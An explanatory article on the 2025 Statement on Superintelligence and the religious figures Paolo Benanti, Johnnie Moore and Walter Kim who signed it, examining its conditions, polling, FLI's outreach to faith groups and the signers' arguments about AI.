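# Religious leaders who signed the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

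## What does the Statement on Superintelligence ask for, and which religious figures signed it?

The Statement on Superintelligence is a one-sentence public appeal, with a short preamble, for a prohibition on building AI that far exceeds human ability. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American nonprofit that dates from 2014 and campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, released it on 22 October 2025. RTHK's *Over 700 leaders urge caution in super AI race* (2025) put the number of first signers at more than 700, among them scientists, former officials, business people and entertainers. Announcing the launch for FLI, Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, also named three religious figures: Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who advises the Vatican on AI, and the American evangelical leaders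 Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim. (FLI's web copy of this press release carries the date 27 March 2026, but the text is from October 2025.)

By then, most of the large AI developers were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match people in every kind of intellectual work, and some were aiming beyond it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said in September 2025 that superintelligence could arrive within five years, RTHK reported.

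### The prohibition and its two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* defines superintelligence in its preamble as AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The preamble says that AI tools may bring health and prosperity, but that many leading companies intend to build superintelligence within the coming decade. People fear that this could lead to economic obsolescence, loss of freedom, dignity and control, dangers to national security, and possibly human extinction. The statement aims to make it common knowledge that a growing number of experts and public figures oppose the rush to superintelligence.

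The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", with two conditions for lifting it. The first is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the second is "strong public buy-in".

Because the prohibition applies to development, a company could breach it before selling anything. But the statement's definition of superintelligence is strict. A system that beat every living mathematician but failed at ordinary office work would not meet it. In the press release, Hardin used a looser definition, AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks, which a system could meet well before it met the statement's definition.

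Both conditions must be met before the prohibition is lifted, but the statement doesn't require anyone to lift it then. Someone who thinks that nobody should ever build superintelligence can therefore sign alongside someone who wants it soon, provided it is safe. This matters for clergy because the text contains no religious or moral test. Scientists settle the first condition and the public settles the second, so churches have a say only as part of the public.

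FLI did not specify who would impose the prohibition, whether national governments or some international body, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. It also did not explain how to decide when scientists agree, including which disciplines count, how large a majority is "broad", and whether researchers employed by AI companies count. Nor did it specify how to measure public buy-in. Two days after the release, the Spanish technology blogger Alvy (2025) asked in *Una declaración sobre la superinteligencia en tono «pasivo-agresivo»* how anyone would define the consensus, and whether only developed countries, only adults or only "educated" people would count.

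A ban based on what a system can do is also difficult to apply, because nobody can test a system for superintelligence until it exists. An authority would have to step in earlier, based on warning signs. FLI has since proposed some of the missing details. In September 2026 its president and chief executive, Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, called on every country to license AI systems both before development and before release, to hold executives criminally liable for significant harm, and to shut companies out of the market if they fail basic safety requirements. He also called for a halt to recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI systems to produce more capable AI systems. Benanti, Moore and Kim had signed the Statement on Superintelligence eleven months earlier, so their signatures do not endorse these later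 demands.

Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher who signed the Statement, said in the press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". He called it a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology whose own developers see a significant chance of human extinction. This is a fair account of the first condition. Regulators keep new drugs off the market until the makers have shown them to be safe, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. Russell's description fits the second condition badly, because a safety rule no longer blocks a product once it is safe, whereas the Statement would keep a superintelligence illegal if the public did not want it, even if every scientist trusted it.

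Russell's phrase makes more sense in light of FLI's March 2023 open letter. As Zvi Mowshowitz recalls in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence*, that letter called for an immediate pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. It was a typical moratorium, with a minimum duration and a technical threshold. The Statement has neither, and it would prohibit a narrower range of work for potentially much longer.

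### The poll

FLI released a poll of Americans with the Statement, which was the closest anyone came at the time to measuring public buy-in. Hardin reports that 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. In answer to another question, 73% favoured robust regulation, and only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development.

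The 64% combines two different opinions. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30% of adults thought people should never develop superhuman AI, and a further 34% would accept it only after confirmation that it can be made safe and kept under control. The 30% want more than the Statement's minimum. Max Tegmark, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who was then FLI's president, overstated the result when he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He seems to have subtracted the 5% from 100, which counts everyone who gave any other answer, presumably including the undecided, as an opponent of the race. The poll is good evidence that few Americans liked the companies' course, but it covers only one country and offers little guide to what people would think if scientists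 did come to agree.

### How many signed, and which clergy

The latest count is 134,015 signatures, from the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) index of its open letters. The index is undated, but its newest entry is from 24 March 2026, so the count is from then or later. The Statement's own site has shown 71,390, also undated, which is very probably an older count. According to FLI's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*, the Statement had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of October 2025. On 12 November, the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters cited more than 91,000 in Patheos' *AI and Public Theology* (2025). If those counts are on the same basis, the 71,390 figure is from early November.

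The totals should be treated with some caution because 5,000 of the 71,390 signatures came through a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI checks email addresses, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a member of its vetting team review the signatures it publishes. On the day of the release, the forum user plex (2025) remarked in *Statement on Superintelligence* that Ekō's checks looked lighter. The range of signers matters more than their number. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described them as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety, and mentioned religious leaders among them.

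Of those religious leaders, Hardin named three.

The press release lists **Paolo Benanti**, a professor of moral philosophy, as "Papal AI Advisor". It does not quote him, so any account of his reasons has to rely on his other writing. His signature does not commit the Holy See. When an interviewer asked when he and the Vatican had begun to take AI seriously, he answered that "the Vatican and I are two different entities" (Tews, *How the Vatican Is Shaping the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*).

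**Johnnie Moore** leads the Congress of Christian Leaders. Perrigo reports in *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* that Moore also founded the public relations firm Kairos and sat on Donald Trump's evangelical executive board during Trump's first presidential campaign. In the press release, Moore called creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and unnecessary.

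**Walter Kim** was president of the National Association of Evangelicals, a body of American evangelical churches and organisations. He warned that a race to build superintelligence without "morally informed parameters" would put at risk the good AI could do.

There is no firm list of religious signers beyond these three, so the total number of clergy who signed is not established. Hardin wrote of "religious leaders" without counting them, and FLI's October newsletter groups the signers into categories such as Nobel laureates, business leaders and artists, but has no religious category.

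Several similar documents were circulating at the time, so their signers could be mistaken for signers of the Statement. On 23 October, a day after the Statement's release, Moore and Kim signed a separate Joint Statement on AI ethics in Rome. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* reported that their co-signers included Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Rabbi David Bashevkin, but this is not evidence that either man signed FLI's text. Peters welcomed the Statement and had co-signed an evangelical letter to President Trump in May 2025, but in his article he does not describe himself as one of the Statement's signers. Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders is also listed among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), another separate document.

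### FLI's work with religious groups

By the time the three leaders signed, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had been courting religious leaders since at least the spring of 2024. FLI's *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures* describes the project and argues that some 84% of the world's people belong to a traditional religion, but those who make the important decisions about AI seldom hear from them. The project has published essays by Hindu, Catholic, Jewish, Muslim and Buddhist writers, and its staff have hosted or joined meetings in places including Cambridge and Abuja.

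In October 2024, Tegmark spoke at a forum at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in the Vatican. He urged the Catholic Church to distinguish clearly between AI tools that help people and the pursuit of a "digital god" that could escape human control. In a Catholic News Service report on the Diocese of Scranton's website, he cites human cloning as a precedent, saying that the Church came out against it, that it is now illegal everywhere, and that "clear moral leadership" could have a similar effect on new technology.

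Three meetings in 2025 relate more directly to the Statement. On 21 May, Tegmark and Moore sat on a panel at the Catholic University of America in Washington, where Moore launched the letter to Trump. In July, the All Africa Conference of Churches, with FLI's support, gathered 25 African bishops and archbishops in Nairobi for two days of talks, and Will Jones, who runs FLI's religious work, led sessions on the race to AGI. On 12 September in Rome, Benanti assembled a working group that included Tegmark, Russell and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The group produced the Fraternity appeal to Pope Leo XIV, which already called for superintelligence to be prohibited. FLI published the Statement less than six weeks later.

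FLI also pays for religious work on AI. Its largest programme, described in the Future of Life Institute's *Request for Proposals on religious projects tackling the challenges posed by the AGI race*, offered between $30,000 and $300,000 per project and up to $1.5 million in all. Applicants had to propose moral "red lines" for AI. They could choose their own, but FLI gave the letter to Trump and the Fraternity appeal as examples. The results list sixteen projects, ranging from work by Orthodox scholars in eastern Europe to a Reform Jewish programme for rabbis. The Future of Life Institute's *Faith Matters Foundation* (2026) records a separate grant of $174,000 for Organized Intelligence, a Latter-day Saint initiative. FLI has also supported a curriculum for pastors and imams, announced in the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST and AI and Faith Launch Religious Voices and Responsible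 AI Initiative*.

### Were the signers independent?

In the press release, Aguirre complained that the companies' course was out of step with what "religious leaders feel is right". That presents the clergy as independent of FLI, but FLI had spent well over a year encouraging religious leaders to speak out, so it is reasonable to ask how far their views reflected its own.

There is no sign that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid Kim, Moore or Benanti. None of the sixteen project summaries mentions Kim's association, Moore's Congress or any body of Benanti's. FLI planned to decide on these grants in May 2026, and its call for proposals cites the Joint Statement of 23 October 2025 as a recent example, so FLI must have written the call after the three men had signed. FLI's *2025 Grants* lists only one explicitly faith-based project, Organized Intelligence. It also lists a grant to HITRECORD,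 the company of the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt, who signed the Statement and supplied a quotation for the press release. These sources don't rule out a payment to the three men, because the 2025 page covers only some of that year's grants and FLI mentions earlier "bespoke grants" and contracts for religious projects.

The closer ties are in wording and publicity. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) hosts the letter to Trump on its website as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), and Perrigo reported that FLI representatives passed the letter to journalists. Moore's quotation in the October press release repeats a sentence of that letter almost word for word, including the phrase "smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Benanti later set out his views in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, an essay for Transformer. FLI is a donor to Transformer's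 publisher, which Transformer disclosed in its report on the Statement.

The signers had their own concerns about AI, independent of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Benanti began doctoral research on the ethics of technology in 2009, five years before FLI existed. Kim's association, the National Association of Evangelicals, had a separate dispute with Washington over AI regulation. In June 2025, Kim signed a letter from the Logos & Sofia Coalition (2025), a group of faith leaders. The association's *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the letter aimed to stop Congress from barring states from regulating AI.

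This answers the charge that their concern came from FLI. The answer is weaker on superintelligence in particular, because Kim's letter was about the powers of the states, and FLI had some part in both texts in which Moore and Benanti had already opposed building such machines. But the letter to Trump also contains statements that FLI is unlikely to have drafted for itself. Moore and his co-signers told the president that America must win the AI race and that they did not want to see "the AI revolution slowing". Two years earlier, FLI had asked the whole industry to stop for six months.

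## Why did Paolo Benanti sign, and what has he argued about AI?

Paolo Benanti does not seem to have explained publicly why he signed the Statement, and he does not mention it in his later essay on superintelligence. The best evidence of his reasons is the Fraternity appeal, which he helped draft and which contains almost the same demand. He and his colleagues presented it in Rome on 12 September 2025, 40 days before FLI released the Statement, so by October he was repeating an earlier position.

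### Career and standing at the Vatican

Benanti, a Roman born in 1973, left university in 1999 to join the Third Order Regular of St Francis, a branch of the Franciscans. He completed a doctorate in moral theology at the Pontifical Gregorian University in 2012, with a prize-winning thesis on cyborgs and the human body. He seems unlikely to object to technology as such, since his biography in the Lucy Institute's *RISE AI Conference* quotes his view that "the human condition is a techno-human condition" because people have been transforming the world for 70,000 years.

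Benanti taught for years at the Gregorian University and is an associate professor at LUISS, a university in Rome. The UN secretary-general appointed him to an advisory body on AI, according to *Intelligenze artificiali e intelligenze incarnate*, an article in the Jesuit journal La Civiltà Cattolica. He heads the Italian government's commission on how AI affects media and journalism. He also chairs the labour ministry's ethics committee on AI and work, according to Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*.

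Sources differ on whether Benanti still advises the pope. Hardin called him "Papal AI Advisor" in October 2025. A month earlier, a fellow drafter had described him in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) as a former adviser to Pope Francis. Both descriptions can be true, since Francis died in April 2025 and Benanti could now be advising Leo XIV. His byline in Transformer is "AI and technology advisor to the Vatican", which doesn't mention a pope. In October 2026, ABC News in Australia still called him the pope's AI adviser.

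It is unclear whether Leo has given Benanti a formal appointment. Under Francis he held formal posts, including full membership of the Pontifical Academy for Life, the Vatican's bioethics body, from 2021. Even then, Heuer (2025), in *The Pope’s AI guru on the human impact of tech*, called him only the Vatican's "semi-official voice" on technology. He may have become less central since. SettimanaNews' *Dossier Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) contrasts the early period of the Vatican's work on AI, when its best-known figure was a Franciscan (almost certainly Benanti), with the present, when the Dominican Eric Salobir has emerged as the person behind some of its contacts with the technology world.

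### How the Fraternity appeal came about

The appeal came out of a two-day event in Rome that St Peter's Basilica promoted. The Vatican's *World Meeting on Human Fraternity 2025* (2025) announced fifteen round tables on subjects from the environment to AI. The Fratelli Tutti Foundation, a Vatican body, had started the AI project after Leo's election in May. According to LeggeZero, the Italian journalist Riccardo Luna invited experts and coordinated their work over about 100 days.

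The Future of Life Institute credits Benanti with assembling and leading the group. *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (2025) is more exact, listing Luna as the coordinator and Benanti as the scientific coordinator. The eighteen drafters also include Bengio, Hinton, Russell, Tegmark, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane, the Nigerian digital-rights activist Nnenna Nwakanma and the musician will.i.am. Hinton, Russell and will.i.am also later signed the Statement.

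The group first met online for several months. In *What I Learned About Artificial Intelligence at the Vatican*, the investor Conny Boersch recalls that he expected to talk mostly about medicine, productivity and education, but that the discussions were mostly about the risks. Many of the scientists were far more worried than public debate had led him to expect, and some raised the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's existence. Boersch didn't agree with every recommendation, and he remembers lively arguments about defence and security.

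On 11 September most of the group met at the offices of the Fabric of St Peter, which looks after the basilica, and went through the text line by line. Hinton and Harari followed online. LeggeZero reports that the drafters argued over commas and over the meaning of new terms such as "superintelligence". It is therefore very unlikely that Tegmark or anyone else added the clause on superintelligence without Benanti noticing.

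The drafters, who called themselves "an independent roundtable", addressed their appeal to the pope, world leaders and "all People of Good Will". It does not have the Church's authority.

### What the drafters asked for

*Fraternity in the age of AI* sets out eleven principles, including that people must use AI "as a tool, not an authority". It describes building uncontrollable systems and handing over too many decisions to machines as morally unacceptable, and calls for the law to forbid both.

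Another principle reserves moral and legal agency for humans. AI systems would remain objects in law, like cars or buildings, and could not have legal personhood or rights. LeggeZero explains that this is meant to make designers, suppliers or users answer for any damage a system causes, so that a company or politician cannot escape responsibility by blaming the machine.

The drafters also want to bar AI from life-or-death decisions in war, policing, border control, healthcare and the courts, but the scope of this ban is unclear. Boersch summarises it as a rule against delegating such decisions "entirely" to algorithms, which would let a doctor or an officer rely heavily on a machine's advice. The English text does not contain that qualification, but it forbids AI systems to "make" the decisions, which arguably still permits systems that only advise.

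To enforce this, the drafters called for a binding international treaty and an independent supervisor with enforcement powers. LeggeZero compares the supervisor to the International Atomic Energy Agency and suggests it could inspect large AI laboratories. The FLI statement Benanti signed in October doesn't specify who would impose its prohibition, so the plan he had already backed was more definite on this point.

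The remaining principles cover monopolies, mass surveillance, addictive design, AI's use of energy and water, and the race between companies and countries. The drafters also claimed a right to live free of AI, which could, for example, require public offices to let people deal with a human being.

### The clause on superintelligence

The drafters placed their demand about superintelligence under the principle that AI must remain a tool. It corresponds closely to the Statement:

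| | Fraternity appeal, 12 September 2025 | Statement, 22 October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | "development of superintelligence" | "the development of superintelligence" |
| Restriction | "should not be allowed until" | "a prohibition", "not lifted before" |
| Scientific condition | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" |
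| Public condition | "clear and broad public consent" | "strong public buy-in" |
| Meaning of superintelligence | "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence" | AI that "can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" |

Both texts state the scientific condition in the same eleven words. This can hardly be a coincidence, and the obvious link is Tegmark, who helped draft the appeal while president of FLI. Benanti's group published the appeal before the Statement came out, but this does not establish who wrote the words first, because FLI may already have had a draft of the Statement that the group borrowed from.

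Tegmark and Benanti have used other similar phrases. On the day of the launch, Tegmark told a reporter that he would be delighted if the pope wrote that AI should be "our tool, not our master", according to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges ‘covenant of humanity’* (2025). Benanti later wrote that AI must remain a tool and never become a master. The wording alone doesn't show who influenced whom.

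The differences are small, but they mostly make the appeal stricter. "Consent" suggests that the public has a right to refuse, whereas "buy-in" is closer to enthusiasm for someone else's plan. The Italian version, *Fraternità nell'era dell'IA*, omits "broad" and asks only for "un chiaro consenso pubblico" (clear public consent). The appeal's description of superintelligence is also looser, because a system could have the potential to surpass human intelligence well before it outperformed everyone at nearly everything. But the description covers only "agentic" technologies, meaning systems that pursue tasks with some independence, and FLI's definition has no such limit.

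The drafters also argued that building uncontrollable systems is wrong and that "therefore" nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is controllable. The argument also needs the premise that nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, which the drafters left unstated but Bengio, Hinton and Russell would all have supplied.

This reasoning supports the scientific condition but not the public one. If scientists established that a superintelligence was controllable, it would no longer fall under the ban on uncontrollable systems, whatever the public thought. The public condition needs its own justification, for instance that people should have a say in a technology that would transform their lives.

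### His own argument about superintelligence

Eighteen people negotiated the appeal, so Benanti may not have agreed with every line, but his essay for Transformer removes most of that doubt. In the essay, which had appeared under his name alone by December 2025, he repeats nearly all the appeal's principles, including the two conditions for superintelligence. He also asks for the scientific consensus to be "verified", a word that appears in neither earlier text, but he does not explain who would verify it.

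In the essay, Benanti also makes a religious argument that the appeal's drafters, who came from many faiths and none, had only touched on. For Christians, he writes, human intelligence includes wisdom, moral reasoning and an orientation towards truth and beauty, which are qualities of the soul. He calls confusing a computer's data processing with wisdom "a grave spiritual and ontological error" and warns that people who do so may end up obeying a "lifeless authority".

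One reader who commented on Benanti's essay agreed with its spirit but thought this reasoning risky. The reader wrote that even if humans have souls and machines do not, nobody knows what souls do, so the difference cannot set a limit on what AI will be capable of. The reader is right, and it would be a serious mistake for a Christian to conclude that machines could never be dangerously creative, but Benanti does not conclude this. He allows that AI might reach the "functional benchmarks" of artificial general intelligence without any inner experience, and he argues that a machine that outperformed people could still have no standing to rule them.

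The doctrine of the soul gives a Christian a reason to refuse a machine as master, but it doesn't give any reason to expect that a superintelligence would become one. For that, Benanti relies on the warnings of computer scientists. Someone who rejects his theology could still accept the prohibition because of them.

His argument against rights for AI is weaker. He writes that computers "likely" cannot produce subjective experience, which leaves some chance that they can, but he still wants machines to remain legal objects. Several readers objected to settling this in advance, and one thought it unwise to risk torturing something because of a belief that it has no soul. Benanti would presumably reply, as he says in the essay, that rights belong only to beings capable of duties and moral reflection. Applied strictly, that test would also exclude infants, who have rights according to the Catholic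 Church, so he would need to refine it.

### Algorethics and the Rome Call

Most of Benanti's work concerns AI that already exists. His best-known idea is algorethics, his word for ethical principles put into a form that can guide how algorithms are designed and how they work. The term appears in the title of his 2018 book *Oracoli: Tra algoretica e algocrazia*, where he contrasts it with "algocracy", or rule by algorithms.

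In an interview with Agasso (2024) for La Stampa, Benanti said that if engineers could give ChatGPT the ability to doubt its own answers, they would have made something that respects human nature much more. He did not say how engineers could do this, but a hospital that uses AI to suggest diagnoses gives an idea of what it might involve.

The ethical principle is that the doctor should decide, knowing how far to trust the machine. To apply this in software, developers need something they can measure, such as the system's estimate of the chance that its diagnosis is wrong. They then choose a limit, say 5%. If the estimate is below the limit, the system shows the doctor both its suggestion and the estimate. If it is above, the system requests more tests instead of offering a diagnosis. The developers also have to compare the estimates with real cases. If the system gave 1,000 diagnoses a 5%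 chance of error, about 50 should be wrong. If 200 are wrong, the system is underestimating its chance of error and the doctors are trusting it too much.

The 5% limit is an ethical choice, although it looks like a technical setting, because a lower limit spares some patients a wrong diagnosis but means more time and further tests for others. Somebody has to make that choice and take responsibility for it.

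In the same interview, Benanti said that one can teach ethics only to someone with subjectivity, an inner life. In algorethics, people therefore decide what is right, build limits into the machine, and remain responsible for the results, rather than trying to turn the machine into a moral being. This is consistent with the Fraternity appeal's principle that only humans have moral agency.

The idea reached technology companies through the Rome Call, which the Pontifical Academy for Life signed in February 2020 with Microsoft, IBM and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce joined later, and Jewish and Muslim representatives also took part. Benanti told Decode39 that he had contributed to the Vatican's work on AI as scientific director of the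 RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis established for that purpose.

The Rome Call's six principles concern how companies should build and use AI, but none names a kind of system they should not build. When Benanti backed a prohibition in 2025, he went beyond anything he had asked the Call's corporate signers to accept.

### Who owns the machines

In 2026 Benanti has talked mainly about power. Speaking to Decode39 about Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, he said the problem "is not the algorithm itself" but the concentration of computing power in a few private companies that answer to no democratic body. He compared this with the nineteenth century, when industrialists gained control over how millions of people lived and worked. Leo XIII responded with an encyclical on labour, *Rerum Novarum*, which Benanti argued was not about the steam engine.

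He drew practical conclusions from three principles of Catholic social teaching. He argued that a few firms should not treat data and platforms as theirs alone, based on the universal destination of goods, the idea that the earth's resources are meant for everyone. He supported democratic control over algorithms that shape a community's life, based on subsidiarity, which holds that decisions belong as close as possible to the people they affect. In his view, human dignity makes automated surveillance and psychological profiling questions of freedom, not privacy.

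Benanti also thinks delay is dangerous. Companies are already building AI into hiring, news, courts and healthcare in ways that will be hard to undo, he said, and each year without proper rules further entrenches those who already hold power. He argued that people notice climate change because they can feel it, but are less likely to notice the power of algorithms because they experience it as convenience. In October 2026, he warned that proposed changes to Australian copyright law risked a "new form of colonialism", ABC News reported.

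Benanti does not mention superintelligence in his answers to Decode39, and he stressed that he was describing the present, not making "a futuristic prediction". The omission suggests that the Statement represents a fairly small part of his thinking about AI, though it doesn't mean he has changed his mind, since the interviewer didn't ask about superintelligence. According to Boersch, the Rome group planned to meet again at the Vatican for three days in July 2026 to discuss AI and nuclear risk, and Benanti may have returned to the larger dangers then.

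### Does algorethics fit with a prohibition?

A programme for building ethics into machines is in tension with a call not to build some of them. If developers can translate principles into software, they could presumably do so for a superintelligence too. Benanti's earlier remarks add to the tension. In an article on the site of the Brazilian institute IHU (2023), he says he fears artificial intelligence less than natural stupidity, which can turn a useful instrument into a deadly weapon. In February 2025, seven months before the appeal, Periódico Avenida (2025) reported his view that the danger lies in whoever applies the technology and not in the technology itself, a view that would normally favour regulating users rather than machines.

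The hospital example suggests how the two positions can fit together. Every step in it relies on people, who choose the limit, compare the estimates with real cases and correct the system when it fails. If a machine outperformed them at almost every cognitive task, they might be unable to correct it or tell whether its estimates were honest. Algorethics works only while people remain in control, so if developers cannot guarantee control, it makes sense to stop them until they can. The remark about users is then less of a problem too, because even a well-meaning user cannot make good use of a machine that nobody controls.

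Benanti does not seem to have made this argument himself, and it does not explain why he began to support a prohibition in 2025. Months of discussion with Bengio, Hinton and Russell may have persuaded him. Boersch says the same discussions changed his own thinking, but Benanti has made no comparable statement.

The Statement fits less well with Benanti's concern about power. Its two conditions for lifting the prohibition would be met if scientists agreed a superintelligence was safe and the public wanted it, even if a single company owned it. But in his essay Benanti also insists that no narrow elite may monopolise the benefits of AI and that machines must not make people redundant. He would therefore have good reasons to oppose that company's superintelligence that are not in the Statement.

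## Why did Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim sign, and what have they argued about AI?

Unlike Benanti, Moore and Kim each gave FLI a reason for signing. Moore, a minister and public relations executive who had sat on Trump's evangelical board, rejected superintelligence in nearly absolute terms. Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals, objected to how companies are pursuing it, which would justify strict regulation almost as well as a prohibition.

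### Their reasons for signing

In the press release, Hardin quotes Moore as calling the creation of superintelligent machines "not only unacceptably dangerous and immoral, but also completely unnecessary". Learning to control such machines would reduce the danger, but they could still be unnecessary if more limited AI tools can bring the same benefits.

"Immoral" is harder to interpret because Moore did not explain it. If he meant that it is wrong to expose everyone to such a danger, his objection would end once the danger did. If he meant that people should never make a mind greater than their own, no scientific finding or opinion poll could meet his objection, and he would want the prohibition to be permanent. The first reading seems more likely, because in the previous sentence he objected to machines "that nobody knows how to control".

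Kim warned that a race to build superintelligence "without clear and morally informed parameters" could spoil AI's potential to relieve suffering. His warning does not rule out building superintelligence slowly and under strict rules.

The Statement also leaves out Kim's condition, so governments could lift the prohibition before anyone had set moral limits on the use of superintelligence. In that respect it is laxer than his stated reason for signing, though it is also stricter because it prohibits all development for now. Signing was still reasonable, since a prohibition would allow time to work out the limits he wants.

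### The letter to Trump

Most of Moore's position goes back to the 21 May 2025 open letter to Trump, which FLI representatives gave to journalists. Moore led it with Samuel Rodriguez, the president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference, who had spoken at Trump's 2017 inauguration, according to Perrigo. Both men had reason to expect Trump to listen. Chow (2025) notes in *How Christian Leaders Are Challenging the AI Boom* that white evangelicals make up roughly a quarter of American voters.

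In the letter, hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the signers called Trump "the AI President" and credited his position to "Divine Providence". They described his role with their one biblical phrase, "such a time as this", from the Book of Esther. They drew on the technology industry to describe the dangers of AI, citing Elon Musk's warnings, Bill Gates's prediction of mass unemployment and Sam Altman's remark that AI might end the world.

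Their religious argument is less developed. They wrote that machines more capable than humans raise "profound theological and ethical questions", without naming any. They also claimed, without giving examples, that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. That claim is too sweeping. In Genesis, God puts Adam in the garden to tend it, which suggests that work is good for people, but hard toil comes later, as a punishment.

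In the letter, Moore and his co-signers favoured "powerful AI tools that help cure diseases and solve practical problems" and opposed uncontrollable machines smarter than humans, in a sentence Moore reused in October. They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or assign an existing agency, to consider what AI should do as well as what it can do, but they did not ask him to ban such machines. In an interview for Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, Moore said the council should be "non-partisan and merit-based", independent of lobbyists, and include people who are not motivated entirely by profit.

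Between May and October, Moore went from requesting a council to backing a prohibition. He also dropped the sentence's religious opening, "As people of faith, we believe", and added that superintelligence is dangerous, immoral and unnecessary. He does not seem to have explained the change. The historian Yuval Noah Harari also called superintelligence "completely unnecessary" in the press release, so Moore may have picked up that argument from FLI or other signers.

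A week after the letter came out, Fox News counted 18 signers. FLI's copy now lists 32, and at least nine belong to Rodriguez's organisation or to the Assemblies of God, a Pentecostal denomination whose general superintendent, Doug Clay, signed. The others include a Latter-day Saint, a retired Church of England vicar, a former telecommunications official from the first Bush administration and the theologian Ted Peters. Walter Kim is not on the list. The Kim listed is Ray Kim, of the International Center for Religion & Diplomacy.

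### Winning the race without superintelligence

Moore and his co-signers told Trump that they were not encouraging America to do "anything but win the AI race". This is difficult to reconcile with the Statement's prohibition. Perrigo reported that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first, and that his AI adviser David Sacks had warned that regulation would threaten America's position. If Moore and his co-signers meant that race, America could win it only by building something close to what the Statement would prohibit, because Perrigo describes AGI as AI that can do any task better than a human expert.

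Moore avoids the contradiction if he means a race to build the best tools. Writing for Patheos, Peters connected the letter's patriotism with its warnings differently, suggesting that if America dominated the technology, it could perhaps protect the rest of the world from the damage. But an American lead would help only if America then chose to stop, and the letter has no plan for what to do if China carried on.

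Moore described himself to the Christian Post as "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted America to innovate faster than any other country, but he also listed dangers, including the use of AI as a weapon, the disruption of office work and "uncontrollable machines". He added that failing to teach the public about AI's benefits has a cost too, and said that "bad, paranoid policy" after the Chernobyl disaster had stopped nuclear power in the United States for 30 years. (He was exaggerating, because American reactors kept running, although companies began building almost no new ones.)

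The nuclear example is awkward for Moore because he later signed the Statement. Its second condition could let a frightened public block a safe technology for decades, which is what he believes happened to nuclear power. He could answer that a superintelligence would be far more dangerous than a reactor and that nobody needs one, but his case would then depend heavily on ordinary AI tools being enough.

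### The Joint Statement

Moore and Kim were both in Rome for a two-day summit on AI ethics when FLI released the Statement on 22 October 2025. At the summit, they signed the Joint Statement with other Christian and Jewish leaders. Christian Daily dates that signing to 23 October, but Deseret News (2025) published photographs of it dated 22 October, and Peters gives the same date, so it almost certainly happened on the day the Statement was released.

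The American Security Foundation sponsored the summit and organised the text, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). About 40 people took part in the summit, which Benanti helped open.

The signers started from the belief that all people, "formed in the image and likeness of our Creator", have inherent dignity and rights, and a responsibility to look after the world. They also cited the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the Rome Call. Their five principles for AI are accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity and the common good.

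Some of their demands are more concrete. They want independent evaluation of AI systems and protection for children, and they want AI systems to cite their sources and limitations, as the National Association of Evangelicals explains. In a passage that Peters quotes, they reject AI as a replacement for friends, romantic partners and religious authorities, and they also reject addictive design. (Kim's association calls this document the "Rome Call for AI Ethics", which is the name of the 2020 text. The five principles it lists are those of the Joint Statement, whereas the Rome Call has six.)

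The signers wrote that, "above all", people must "refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements". In Jewish and Christian teaching, idolatry means giving something else the devotion owed to God. Perrigo quotes a January 2025 Vatican document warning that AI may be more seductive than the old idols because it can speak, or at least seem to. But rejecting idolatry is not enough to show that nobody should build a superintelligence, because people could refuse to worship one that already existed, and they could idolise an ordinary chatbot.

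The signers separately called it a "collective moral red line" that nobody should build superintelligence "until we agree" that people can control it safely and that the public wants it. They reasoned that AI can truly serve humanity only if it remains a tool.

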